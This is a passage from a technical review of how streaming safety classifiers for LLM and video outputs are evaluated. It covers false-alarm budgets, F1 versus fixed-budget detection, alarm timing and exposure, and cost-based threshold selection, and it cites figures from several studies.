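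*Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) treats Qwen3Guard-Stream as having a single fixed operating point, but Zibakhsh and colleagues set it to two budgets. The two studies used different sizes of the model, but both belong to a family that produces scores at every token, so a comparison at the same false-alarm rate was probably possible.

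Coarse scores can also prevent classifiers from having the same false-alarm rate, because they may leave part of the budget unused, as with GPT-4o's phishing ratings. If 40 of 1,000 safe streams have the highest possible score, the classifier can use most of a 5% budget but none of a 1% budget.

Chegini and colleagues found this problem when they asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. When the model answered without reasoning, average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10.0% with the stated numbers and 30.6% with the label's probability as the score. On several collections, recall with the stated numbers was zero. The two scores ranked the texts similarly, but the stated numbers were too coarse for a strict threshold.

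Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports similar crowding in GuardReasoner-VL, a guard for text and images that reasons before each verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall with a 1% false-positive budget. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, calculates a score without writing any reasoning. Its scores are more evenly spread, so an operator can adjust its threshold to fit a budget.

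Na's streaming test used a threshold chosen to stop harmful answers early, not to meet a fixed false-alarm rate. ResponseGuard checked the answer after each sentence and stopped it if the score reached 0.5. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, at a median point 7% of the way through, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. If 1% of answers were harmful, only about 3% of its interruptions would be correct. A threshold of 0.56 still interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers, but the paper does not give the corresponding rate for benign ones. The test therefore shows how ResponseGuard performs with a threshold that allows many false alarms, and it is unclear what share of harmful answers it would interrupt with a 5% budget.

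### Thresholds chosen for F1 or fixed at 0.5

Many studies do not use a budget even when scores are available. Li and Xue, for example, trained a probe on verdicts from the guard Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and saved its scores for every token. For each dataset, they replayed these scores through about 20,000 alarm rules and kept the one with the highest F1. The rules differed in settings such as the threshold, the smoothing method, the number of high scores needed for an alarm and the interval between checks.

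This search can find a better alarm rule without generating the answers again, but it doesn't limit false alarms. The best of the 20,000 combinations may also have scored well partly by chance, so F1 could be lower on new answers. With a check at every second token, F1 was 0.899 on a Chinese dataset from the researchers' company, 0.750 on BeaverTails and 0.792 on CSSBench, a set of Chinese texts written to evade moderation. These scores measure agreement with the guard whose verdicts the probe was trained on.

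In a separate test, Li and Xue used human labels for 500 unsafe and 500 safe answers from BeaverTails. The false-alarm rates below follow from precision and recall.

| Threshold | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.93 | 35% | 0.50 | About 3% |
| Chosen for the highest F1 | 0.80 | 79% | 0.795 | About 20% |

Tuning for F1 more than doubled the detection rate but raised false alarms about sevenfold. The new threshold has a higher F1 on the balanced test, but it would have a lower one if only 1% of answers were harmful. F1 would then fall from about 0.18 at the default threshold to 0.07 at the new one, and precision from about 12% to 4%. The two guards in the study had an F1 of about 0.85, higher than the probe's at either threshold, but comparing F1 values does not show how much the probe would detect at each guard's false-alarm rate.

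*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Its classifier reads a generator's hidden states and selects which layers to use at each token. The paper calculated response F1 from the verdict at the last token only, and streaming F1 by counting an answer as flagged if the classifier raised an alarm at any token.

Streaming F1 and response F1 can rank classifiers differently. On one set of answers to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, ADTGuard had the higher streaming F1 (85.9 against 80.8 for Qwen3Guard-Stream), but Qwen3Guard-Stream had a slightly higher response F1 (84.6 against 83.9). ADTGuard checked every token, while Qwen3Guard-Stream checked every ten tokens and raised an alarm for "controversial" as well as unsafe content. Neither classifier had a budget, so part of the difference in F1 may come from these choices.

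Wei and colleagues also published error counts for some versions of ADTGuard. They used 467 safe and 533 unsafe answers to test two ways of training it. The first labelled every token of a harmful answer as harmful. The second gradually moved the labels towards the point where the classifier's own risk estimate rose.

| Training labels | False alarms | Harmful answers missed | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Streaming F1 |
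|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token harmful | 137 | 10 | 29% | 98% | 87.7 |
| Gradually adjusted | 38 | 31 | 8% | 94% | 93.6 |

The first version has a higher detection rate, but the second has a much higher F1. The second is probably better for most uses, since it has 99 fewer false alarms and misses only 21 more harmful answers. But part of the difference may be that the first version gives higher scores to everything. Raising the first version's threshold until it flags 8% of safe answers, as the second does, would show how much the new labels improved the classifier's ability to separate harmful from safe text.

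### What each measure is good for

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a harmful stream score higher than a safe one? |
| F1 at the native threshold | How well does the released classifier balance precision and detection on traffic like the test set? |
| Detection at a fixed budget | How many harmful streams does the classifier catch if it may interrupt at most a given share of safe ones? |

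AUROC is useful during development, before researchers have chosen a threshold. It uses the scores of all safe streams, so it usually varies less between test samples than detection at a 1% budget, which depends on the ten highest-scoring streams in a set of 1,000. Researchers can also use it to compare classifiers whose scores have different scales. The main objection is that most of the area under the curve lies at false-alarm rates no operator would accept. AUPRC reduces this problem by giving more weight to the highest-scoring streams.

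F1 at the native threshold measures the performance a customer gets without changing any settings. It can be computed for services that return only a verdict, and many operators may never adjust the threshold. However, the developers may have chosen the threshold for a different definition of harm or a different share of harmful text. A low F1 can then mean either that the classifier is poor or that its threshold is unsuitable, and the two need different fixes.

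Detection at a fixed budget is the most direct measure for an operator who has decided how many safe users the system may interrupt. It also prevents a classifier from ranking higher just because it flags more. However, it requires classifier scores and many safe streams, and the results apply only to the budgets tested. Researchers could also choose the budget that makes their own classifier look best, unless they fix it before the test.

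*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a guard for user prompts in Taiwan. Its headline figures are an F1 0.289 higher than its starting model's and a false-positive rate 0.037 lower than the strongest competing guard's. The second figure implies false-positive rates of about 0.2% for TWGuard and 3.9% for the competitor, but a stricter threshold could also produce this difference. Detection rates at the same false-positive rate would show whether TWGuard recognises harm better than the competitor.

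### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Generate the answers once and run every classifier on the same stored streams. Keep the streams for setting thresholds apart from those for the test, and use safe streams that resemble the intended traffic. If the labels come from a model that also trained one of the classifiers, add a second test with labels from another source, preferably people.

2. Decide what the comparison is about. To compare only the scores, give every classifier the same alarm rule and the same interval between checks. To compare complete systems, let each keep the rule that works best for it on development data. In both cases, calculate the threshold after fixing the rule.

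3. Fix several budgets before looking at the results, for example 10%, 5% and 1%. If one of the classifiers gives only verdicts, measure its false-alarm rate on the calibration streams and add this as another budget for the rest. A curve of detection against false-alarm rate also shows where the order changes.

4. Report the false-alarm rate on the safe test streams next to each detection rate. If the classifiers have clearly different false-alarm rates there, as on the BeaverTails answers, the match has failed for that kind of text. The curves then allow a comparison at equal measured rates.

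5. Give a paired interval for the difference in detection. Among *n* harmful streams, let *u* be the number that only the first classifier catches and *v* the number that only the second catches. The difference in detection rates is (*u* − *v*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²/*n*)/*n*.

The same difference in detection rate can have a narrow or wide interval, depending on how many answers only one of the classifiers caught. At the 5% budget, Qwen3Guard-Stream led ToRA by 1.1 percentage points, or about nine of the 813 answers. If Qwen3Guard-Stream had caught everything ToRA caught and nine more answers, the approximate 95% interval for its lead would be 0.4 to 1.8 points. If it had caught 34 answers that ToRA missed, and missed 25 that ToRA caught, the interval would be −0.7 to 3.0 points, and ToRA might be the better classifier. Readers can't tell which case applies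 from the two detection rates, so the researchers would have to publish the number of disagreements or the interval itself.

This formula treats the thresholds as fixed. To include the sampling error in calibration, an evaluator can draw random samples with replacement from both the calibration and the test streams, recalculate every threshold and record the difference in detection. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval that accounts for sampling error in both calibration and testing. Each repetition has to use the same sampled streams for all classifiers to keep the comparison paired.

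## Measuring whether the alarm comes in time

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate don't measure how early in a stream an alarm comes. Suppose two classifiers each raise an alarm on 90% of harmful streams and 5% of safe ones. If one raises it in the first harmful sentence and the other in the last, users of the slower one read nearly all of the harmful text. Zibakhsh and colleagues saw a milder case with ToRA, which caught 83.6% of unsafe answers at a 5% budget with a median delay of 5 tokens. A trial version trained without labels for where harm begins caught 85.0%, but with a median delay of 25 tokens.

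### Delay, lead and exposure

Timing measures need an onset, the point at which harmful content begins. *HaloGuard 2.0* defines it as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is the start of the procedure.

In an invented stream of 100 tokens, the onset is at token 40 and every token from there on is harmful. The first harmful sentence runs from token 33 to token 52, so its first seven tokens are harmless. The user sees each token as the model produces it, including the one that sets off the alarm, after which the system stops the answer.

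- **Delay** is the number of tokens from the onset to an alarm at or after it. An alarm at token 45 has a delay of 5.
- **Lead** is the number of tokens from an alarm to a later onset. An alarm at token 20 has a lead of 20.
- **On time, late and missed** depend on a deadline. If the deadline is the end of the first harmful sentence, an alarm is on time up to token 52 and late after it. A stream without an alarm is missed.
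- **Exposure** is the amount of harmful content the user sees before the system acts. With an alarm at token 45, the user sees tokens 40 to 45, so the exposure is six tokens.

| Alarm | Delay or lead | Category | Exposure, tokens | Withheld tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 20 | Lead of 20 | On time | 0 | 80 |
| Token 45 | Delay of 5 | On time | 6 | 55 |
| Token 70 | Delay of 30 | Late | 31 | 30 |
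| None | – | Missed | 61 | 0 |

The alarm at token 20 withholds 80 tokens, but 19 of them are harmless, so counting withheld tokens, as *AERIC* does, does not measure how much harm was prevented.

Delay depends only on the classifier, while exposure also depends on the system around it. If the display ran ten tokens behind the model, the user would have seen only 35 tokens when the alarm came at token 45, and the exposure would be zero. If the text kept appearing for 15 more tokens while a second classifier checked the alarm, the exposure would be 21 tokens. The classifier's computing time matters less. Kavumba and colleagues measured several guards and found that a decision took between 24% and 97% of the time Llama 3 8B takes to generate a token, so the decision usually arrives before the next token.

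Exposure also depends on which tokens count as harmful. If the invented answer ended with a harmless safety warning starting at token 70, an alarm at token 70 would come after all the harm. Cao and colleagues count only the harmful frames of a video, and counting everything shown after the onset would have raised their exposure figures by 15.7%.

Average delay covers only the streams that the classifier caught, because a missed stream has no delay. Suppose two classifiers are tested on a set of streams like the invented one. The first catches half of them with a delay of 5 tokens and misses the rest. The second catches the same half with a delay of 5 and the other half with a delay of 30. The second has a longer average delay, 17.5 tokens against 5, but it protects users better because its average exposure is 18.5 tokens against 33.5. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* reports the detection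 rate and the delay among detected streams separately, since assigning an artificial delay to each missed stream would mix the two. Average exposure needs no artificial values because every harmful stream has an exposure, even if the classifier misses it.

Some studies measure from the start of the answer instead. The classifier in *SentGuard* caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and interrupted 7.4% of safe ones. Like Trigger@K, these figures do not measure how much harmful text users saw, because an alarm in the second sentence may come before the onset in one answer and well after it in another.

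### Whether an early alarm counts as a success

Researchers disagree about whether to credit alarms that come before the onset, such as the one at token 20. Felicia and colleagues give their coding-agent monitors no credit for early alarms, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. They also report the average gap between onset and alarm, counting early alarms as negative. This average can hide large errors, since an alarm 20 steps early and another 20 steps late average to zero.

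*NExT-Guard* also treats early alarms as errors. Human annotators marked the harmful tokens in 300 answers, and the paper compares the first marked token with the point where each classifier triggered. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor triggered near the start of the answer much more often than harm began there. The paper suggests that these classifiers may be reacting to keywords.

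For a harmful stream, the best outcome is an alarm before the harm begins, because the user then sees none of it. But the classifier may also stop safe streams that begin in the same way, and an ordinary set of safe answers may contain few of these. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a benchmark built to test for this problem. It includes answers that stay safe after a safe opening and answers that turn harmful after a long safe opening. A classifier that stops both kinds during the opening has not predicted which will turn harmful.

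### Alarms before and after a repetition loop begins

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* is the most detailed study of when alarms fire relative to an onset. It covers repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. De Negri and colleagues propose using the same method for harmful content but have not tested it there.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every answer that reached the limit, decided whether it had fallen into a loop and quoted the place where the loop began. The first token of the quotation is the onset. Human reviewers then checked all the answers in the test sets that had reached the limit. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops and kept 74% of the onsets for Apertus, 92%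 for Llama and 87% for Mistral. In ten Apertus answers, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did. With onsets that late, an alarm in the middle of a loop would have counted as an advance warning, so the main results use the reviewers' onsets.

The classifiers were linear probes on the models' hidden states, trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. The main budget allowed alarms on 5% of the normal answers in a validation set, and the actual rates on the test set were between 4.5% and 5.6%. The table also includes results for budgets of 1% and 10%. The shares before and after the onset are percentages of the loops detected.

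| Model | Budget | Loops detected | Alarms before onset | Alarms at or after onset | Median alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 1% | 98% | 43% | 57% | 38 tokens after |
| | 5% | 100% | 66% | 34% | 172 tokens before |
| | 10% | 100% | 75% | 25% | 253 tokens before |
| Llama | 1% | 97% | 18% | 82% | 250 tokens after |
| | 5% | 100% | 59% | 41% | 137 tokens before |
| | 10% | 100% | 72% | 28% | 368 tokens before |
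| Mistral | 1% | 89% | 8% | 92% | 300 tokens after |
| | 5% | 99% | 26% | 74% | 108 tokens after |
| | 10% | 99% | 38% | 62% | 57 tokens after |

At the 5% budget, most alarms came before the loop started for Apertus and Llama, but after it started for Mistral. The detection rates, all 99% or 100%, do not show this difference. Chance explains only part of the early alarms. When the researchers raised alarms at random tokens with the same 5% budget, 25% of the alarms on Apertus loops came before the loop started, compared with 34% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

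The budget affected timing far more than detection. For Llama, cutting the budget from 10% to 1% lowered the detection rate by only 3 percentage points, but the share of alarms before the onset fell from 72% to 18%. A larger budget allows a lower threshold, which on any one stream either moves the first alarm earlier or leaves it where it is. A classifier can therefore look faster just because its budget is larger, so timing comparisons, like detection comparisons, need matched false-alarm rates.

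De Negri and colleagues also tested a rule that raises an alarm only at the last token of an answer that reaches the length limit. It detected every loop, raised false alarms on at most 0.2% of normal answers and had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But the median alarm came about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the onset, when the loop was over.

AUROC and the detection rate depend only on each answer's highest score, so they don't measure when the alarm comes. In a further experiment, the researchers took the scores of three Apertus probes and shuffled them within each answer. In a second version, they set every score except the highest to the minimum. AUROC and the threshold stayed the same in both versions. At a 1% budget, 95% to 96% of alarms came before the onset when the scores were shuffled, compared with 1% to 2% when only the highest score was kept.

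The early alarms may partly reflect the probes recognising long answers, because a loop for Apertus or Llama usually began after the length at which a normal answer had already ended. The timing also changed with the prompts. On two sources of prompts kept out of training, the probes for Llama and Mistral still detected nearly all loops, but only 20% and 12% of the alarms, respectively, came before the loop began. False alarms fell below 1% on these prompts, so the same thresholds were in effect much stricter. The shares of early alarms were close to the 18% and 8% that the probes reached with a 1% budget on familiar prompts.

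### Requiring several flagged tokens in a row

De Negri and colleagues also tested rules that raise an alarm only after 16 or 64 consecutive tokens have reached the threshold. They recalculated the threshold for each rule to keep the 5% budget. Isolated high scores in normal answers no longer set off alarms, so the threshold could be lower. Lowering it increases *coverage*, the share of tokens in a stretch that reach the threshold. The researchers measured coverage over the 256 tokens before the onset.

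For the Mistral probe, coverage rose from 3% with single tokens to 41% with runs of 64. The share of alarms before the onset stayed at 26%, and the median alarm moved from 108 to 114 tokens after the onset. For a Llama probe with extra trained weights in the layers below it, coverage rose from 49% to 68%, while the share of alarms before the onset fell from 65.5% to 64.1%.

The system has to wait for the run to finish, so the alarms did not come earlier. Suppose the threshold for a single token is 0.8, and the example stream first reaches it at token 45. If the rule requires five tokens in a row, the budget might allow a threshold of 0.6. Tokens 41 to 45 all reach 0.6, so the classifier now flags four more tokens, but the run isn't complete until token 45, and the alarm still comes there. The user sees the same text under both rules, even though an evaluation that reported only coverage would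 show an improvement.

### Forecasting harm and detecting it

StreamGuard forecasts harm, while Qwen3Guard-Stream detects text that has already become unsafe. To make StreamGuard's training target for a partial answer, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations each. A separate guard rated the harmfulness of the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and the average became the target. An opening that promises instructions for making a weapon can therefore have a high target before any instruction appears. An ordinary opening word has a low target if most continuations are harmless, even if the original answer later became harmful.

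The table gives timing results for the 813 unsafe answers from Qwen3GuardTest and false-alarm rates for the harmless answers in XSTest-Resp. The Qwen3Guard-Stream results are for its strict mode.

| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on XSTest-Resp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
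| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

Only the two 8B models have nearly equal false-alarm rates, 4.5% and 4.6%. Of these two, StreamGuard raised the alarm in time for about 22 more of the 813 answers, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. The 3B StreamGuard also beat the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream, but it flagged 6.0% of the harmless answers compared with 4.9%, so a lower threshold could explain its lead. Among the smallest models, StreamGuard had more timely alarms and fewer false ones, but it was also the larger model.

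In the 8B results, of the answers each model caught, StreamGuard caught 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 97.6%, which does not show that forecasting makes alarms earlier. StreamGuard's advantage came from missing fewer answers. It may also have raised its alarms earlier within the permitted time, but the three categories do not measure this.

Kavumba and colleagues trained another version of StreamGuard on the least harmful of the sampled continuations instead of the average, so it needed stronger evidence before flagging an answer. It caught about 91% of the unsafe answers and flagged 4.1% of the harmless ones, close to the 92% and 4.6% of the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream. But it flagged 9.0% of the 813 answers late, compared with 2.2% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and only 82.5% on time.

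### Why the deadline is the end of a sentence

Qwen3GuardTest marks the sentence in which harm begins, but not the exact token. Kavumba and colleagues point out that such a sentence typically opens with neutral words, so the harm usually starts after its first token. They used the sentence's last token as the deadline because the dataset doesn't mark where in the sentence the harm begins. In the invented stream, a deadline at the start of the sentence would be token 33, and an alarm at token 36 would count as late even though nothing harmful had appeared yet.

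The end of the sentence is a lenient deadline. An alarm at token 50 counts as on time, even though the user has already seen 11 harmful tokens. If the important detail comes early in the sentence, the alarm may prevent very little. An on-time rate of 92.6% can therefore include cases where users saw harmful text before the alarm.

De Negri and colleagues object that this scoring also treats an alarm before the harm the same as one partway through the harmful sentence. Qwen3Guard's developers had used a narrower rule on the same benchmark, counting only alarms inside the marked sentence as hits and reporting earlier ones separately. Under that rule, the alarm at token 20 in the invented stream would not be a hit, although it is the only one in the table with no exposure.

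The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 answers. A classifier that recognised harmful requests and raised its alarm at the first token would be on time in all of them, so the test gives little information about answers that turn harmful later. The *SingProbe Technical Report* also notes that harm tends to start early in existing test data, so its benchmark adds long safe openings.

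### Judging the text already shown

An earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes a system with one classifier for requests and another that scores the answer at every token. Its main evaluation judged complete answers and used neither an onset nor a deadline, so it could count an answer as blocked even if the user would have read the harmful part before the alarm.

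To check for this, they took 10,000 attempts to get around the safeguards, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the answer classifier blocked an attempt, they cut the answer at the token whose score first exceeded the threshold. A language model then compared the remaining fragment with an answer from a model without safety training to classify the fragment as harmful or harmless. It labeled 117 fragments harmful, so blocking came too late in 1.17% of the attempts.

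This method measures exposure by content, so a fragment with a few harmful words but no useful information can count as harmless, whereas a token count would include those words. The result depends on the language model's judgement, and the cut is made as if the system stops the stream immediately.

The 1.17% is a share of all attempts, including those that the request classifier blocked before the user saw any answer, so it describes how often the whole system acted too late. Late alarms are a higher share of the answers that the streaming answer classifier stopped, and that share would describe the timing of this classifier alone. If it had stopped 2,000 answers, for instance, 117 late alarms would be 5.9% of them.

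## How large a budget to set: error costs, second checks and production traffic

A 1% budget can be too small for one system and too large for another. The right size depends on how common harmful streams are and how much damage missed streams and false alarms do.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Let *π* be the share of streams that are harmful, *c*<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *c*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss. A classifier with detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F* has an expected loss per stream of

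*L* = (1 − *π*)*F c*<sub>F</sub> + *π*(1 − *D*)*c*<sub>M</sub>.

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so that *F* rises by Δ*F* and *D* by Δ*D*. The extra false alarms cost (1 − *π*)Δ*F c*<sub>F</sub>, and the extra detections save *π*Δ*D c*<sub>M</sub>. The change pays off as long as the saving is larger than the cost, which means as long as

Δ*D*/Δ*F* > *c*<sub>F</sub>(1 − *π*) / (*c*<sub>M</sub>*π*).

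The left side is the slope of the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. This curve usually starts steep and then flattens, so the loss is lowest where its slope equals the right side. A curve measured on test data rises in steps and has no exact slope, so an operator can instead calculate the loss at each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest loss.

If 0.1% of streams are harmful and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the required slope is 0.999/(100 × 0.001), or about 10. Each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate must then raise the detection rate by at least about 10 points. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the required slope is about 1.

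The table applies this to the invented classifier B, which detects 62% of harmful streams at a 2% false-alarm rate. The table covers one million streams, 1,000 of them harmful, and counts each false alarm as one unit of loss.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Misses | Loss if a miss costs 100 | Loss if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
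| 1% | 40% | 9,990 | 600 | 69,990 | 609,990 |
| 2% | 62% | 19,980 | 380 | 57,980 | 399,980 |
| 5% | 80% | 49,950 | 200 | 69,950 | 249,950 |
| 15% | 92% | 149,850 | 80 | 157,850 | 229,850 |

Of these false-alarm rates, 2% is best if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 15% is best if it is 1,000 times as bad. Between 2% and 5%, detection rises by 6 points for each added point of false alarms, which is less than the 10 required in the first case. Between 5% and 15%, it rises by only 1.2 points, but this is still more than the 1 required in the second case.

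If a miss costs 100, a 15% false-alarm rate is worse than having no classifier, because the false alarms alone cost more than 1,000 misses would. Even with perfect detection, a classifier is worth using only if its false-alarm rate is below *πc*<sub>M</sub>/((1 − *π*)*c*<sub>F</sub>), which is about 10% here. An operator can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the classifier.

The costs can also change which classifier is better. The invented classifier A detects 55% of harmful streams at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a miss costs 100, A's loss at that rate is 54,990, slightly below B's lowest loss. If a miss costs 1,000, A's lowest loss in the same range is about 300,000, compared with 230,000 for B.

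At a 2% false-alarm rate, only 620 of B's 20,600 alarms, or 3%, are correct. This low precision alone is not a reason to raise the threshold. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, interrupting a stream is worthwhile when the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 in 101.

The formula treats all misses as equally bad, although a late alarm still prevents some harm. An operator who knows the average exposure at each threshold can replace the miss rate with that exposure and set a cost per harmful token shown.

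### Why developers often name a tolerable rate

Few developers publish a calculation like this. Provost and Fawcett point out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that misclassification costs are usually hard to specify precisely. The prevalence of harm is also uncertain, and it matters just as much. If 0.01% of streams are harmful instead of 0.1%, the required slope rises from 10 to 100. A company can more easily decide to interrupt at most one harmless conversation in a thousand and check whether it stays within that limit.

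For Anthropic's 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues set three such limits. The system could flag at most 5% of single questions from WildChat. On longer WildChat conversations, its false-positive rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than that of the same model without classifiers. On OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the rate could be at most 5 points higher. Within these limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information. An earlier prototype, whose thresholds gave priority to catching harm, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai chat service, a rate they call impractically high.

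Choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An operator who sets classifier B to a 2% false-alarm rate accepts the step from 1% to 2%, which raises detection by 22 points, and rejects the step from 2% to 5%, which raises it by 6 points for each added point of false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, 2% is the best of the listed choices only if a miss is between 45 and 167 times as bad as a false alarm. If the operator believes a miss is a thousand times as bad, the 2% budget is too small.

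*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google DeepMind probe that looks for cyberattack requests in user prompts. The developers gave the miss rate a weight of 5, the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, and the false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity prompts a weight of 2. The data they used to choose the threshold contained only attacks and ordinary prompts, so the threshold depended on the ratio of 50 to 5, which corresponds to a required slope of 10. That slope would be right for 0.1% prevalence if a miss costs 100 false alarms, or for 0.01% prevalence if a miss costs 1,000. Because the weights combine prevalence and cost, we can't tell from them which of these the developers had in mind.

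### Alarms that lead to a second check

A false alarm costs much less if it only sends the stream to a second classifier. Suppose this check costs one-hundredth as much as interrupting a safe stream, and the second classifier stops 95% of the harmful streams it receives and 1% of the safe ones. Checking a safe stream then costs 0.02 times as much as interrupting it, on average, with half from the check itself and half from the risk of a wrongful stop. If 0.1% of streams are harmful and a miss costs 100 times as much as interrupting a safe stream, the required slope for the first classifier falls from about 10 to about 0.2.

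With the second check, classifier B could raise alarms on 15% of safe streams. Together, the two classifiers would interrupt 0.15% of safe streams and stop 87% of harmful ones (92% × 95%). The loss per million streams would be about 15,600, compared with 57,980 when B runs alone at its best threshold in the table.

The second classifier receives only the streams that the first one flags, so it cannot correct the first one's misses. The combined detection rate is therefore at most that of the first classifier. This is another reason to set the first threshold low and let the available computing power limit the number of second checks.

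The Google DeepMind researchers also tried using two thresholds. The probe alone cleared prompts with very low scores and flagged those with very high scores, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to the larger model, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone, but the uncertainty was large.

### An experiment with streamed video

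Cao and colleagues measured how much a second check helps when a model generates video and releases it in short chunks. Each video lasted about five seconds and had 81 frames split into seven chunks. A small guard model read the generator's hidden states and scored each chunk before its frames existed. If the score reached a threshold, the system held the chunk back while a video language model checked its frames. The stream ended if the video language model judged the chunk harmful and otherwise continued.

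The main test used 599 videos, 374 from prompts for harmful content and 225 from harmless prompts. The harmful categories were pornography, violence, disturbing imagery and dangerous sequences of actions. In the table, exposure is the average number of harmful frames shown per video in the 374 videos from harmful prompts.

| Defence | Exposure, frames | Harmless videos interrupted | Frames checked per harmless video |
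|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Guard alone stops the stream | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Video model checks every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Video model checks chunks the guard flags | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Video model checks random chunks | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 |

Checking only the flagged chunks prevented almost as much exposure as checking every chunk, and it required about a fifteenth as much checking on harmless videos. A similar amount of random checking prevented little exposure, so the benefit came from which chunks the guard flagged.

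When the guard could stop streams by itself, its threshold had to be much higher. With a 1% limit on interrupted harmless videos, exposure was 18.82 frames. With the second check, frequent alarms did little damage. In one test of the conformal rule with a 20% budget, the guard flagged at least one chunk in 13.3% of harmless videos. The video model cleared all of these chunks, so no harmless video was interrupted. With the five-frame budget used in the table, the checks delayed a video by an average of 0.14 seconds.

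The interruption rates are uncertain because there were only 225 harmless videos. The 0.4% rate comes from one video (95% interval 0.1% to 2.5%) and the 1.8% rate from four. These counts are too small to show whether checking fewer chunks led to fewer wrongful interruptions.

The researchers also varied the number of frames checked. The last column of the next table is not in the paper. It applies their results to traffic in which one video in 1,000 comes from a harmful prompt, and shows how many extra frames the system must check to prevent one more harmful frame from being shown, compared with the row above.

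| Frames checked per harmless video | Exposure, frames | Extra frames checked per harmful frame avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.25 | – |
| 1.9 | 4.47 | 45 |
| 5.3 | 2.35 | 1,600 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 | 5,700 |
| 19.5 | 1.06 | 22,000 |
| 40.3 | 0.91 | 140,000 |

An operator would increase the budget until preventing another harmful frame costs more than it is worth. The differences between the last rows are small compared with the sampling error, so the highest costs are rough estimates.

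A budget per video also becomes stricter as videos get longer. When Cao and colleagues tripled the number of chunks, exposure was 134 frames without a defence, 8.78 with 6.7 frames checked per harmless video, and 3.76 with 19.7 frames checked.

The guard worked less well when the request changed partway through a video. It reduced exposure from 10.93 frames to 6.63, whereas checking every chunk reduced it to 1.48. The video model could detect the harm, but the guard often did not send it the relevant chunk.

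The main test was also easy for a defence that reads only the prompt. A text filter blocked 366 of the 374 harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. The other eight harmful prompts led to no harmful frames. The guard is therefore more useful for requests that do not state the harm openly.

### How reliable the video labels are

Cao and colleagues used automatic labels to count harmful frames. The labels combined four image-based signals with the output of a video language model. The same model also ran the second checks, which favours the defences that use that model.

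To test for this problem, the researchers relabelled the videos with a separate guard model, SafeWatch-8B. Exposure was then 28.84 frames without a defence, 21.92 with random checks and 0.66 with guard-triggered checks. The three conditions ranked in the same order as before, although all the figures changed.

They also asked 50 people to judge 790 chunks, with at least three judgements per chunk. The result depended on the borderline cases:

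| Borderline chunks count as | Chunks labelled harmful that people also found harmful | Harmful chunks that the labels found |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96.1% | 82.8% |
| Safe | 81.4% | 87.1% |

These figures imply that automatic labeling marked about 14% too few chunks as harmful under the broader definition and about 7% too many under the narrower one.

For 70 complete videos, the researchers recalculated exposure from the human judgements. Exposure was 48.6 frames without a defence, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with guard-triggered checks and 1.2 when the video model checked every chunk. This supports the ranking, although the sample is small. The participants saw six still frames from each chunk, so they may have missed harm visible only in motion.

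### Anthropic's thresholds and refusal rates

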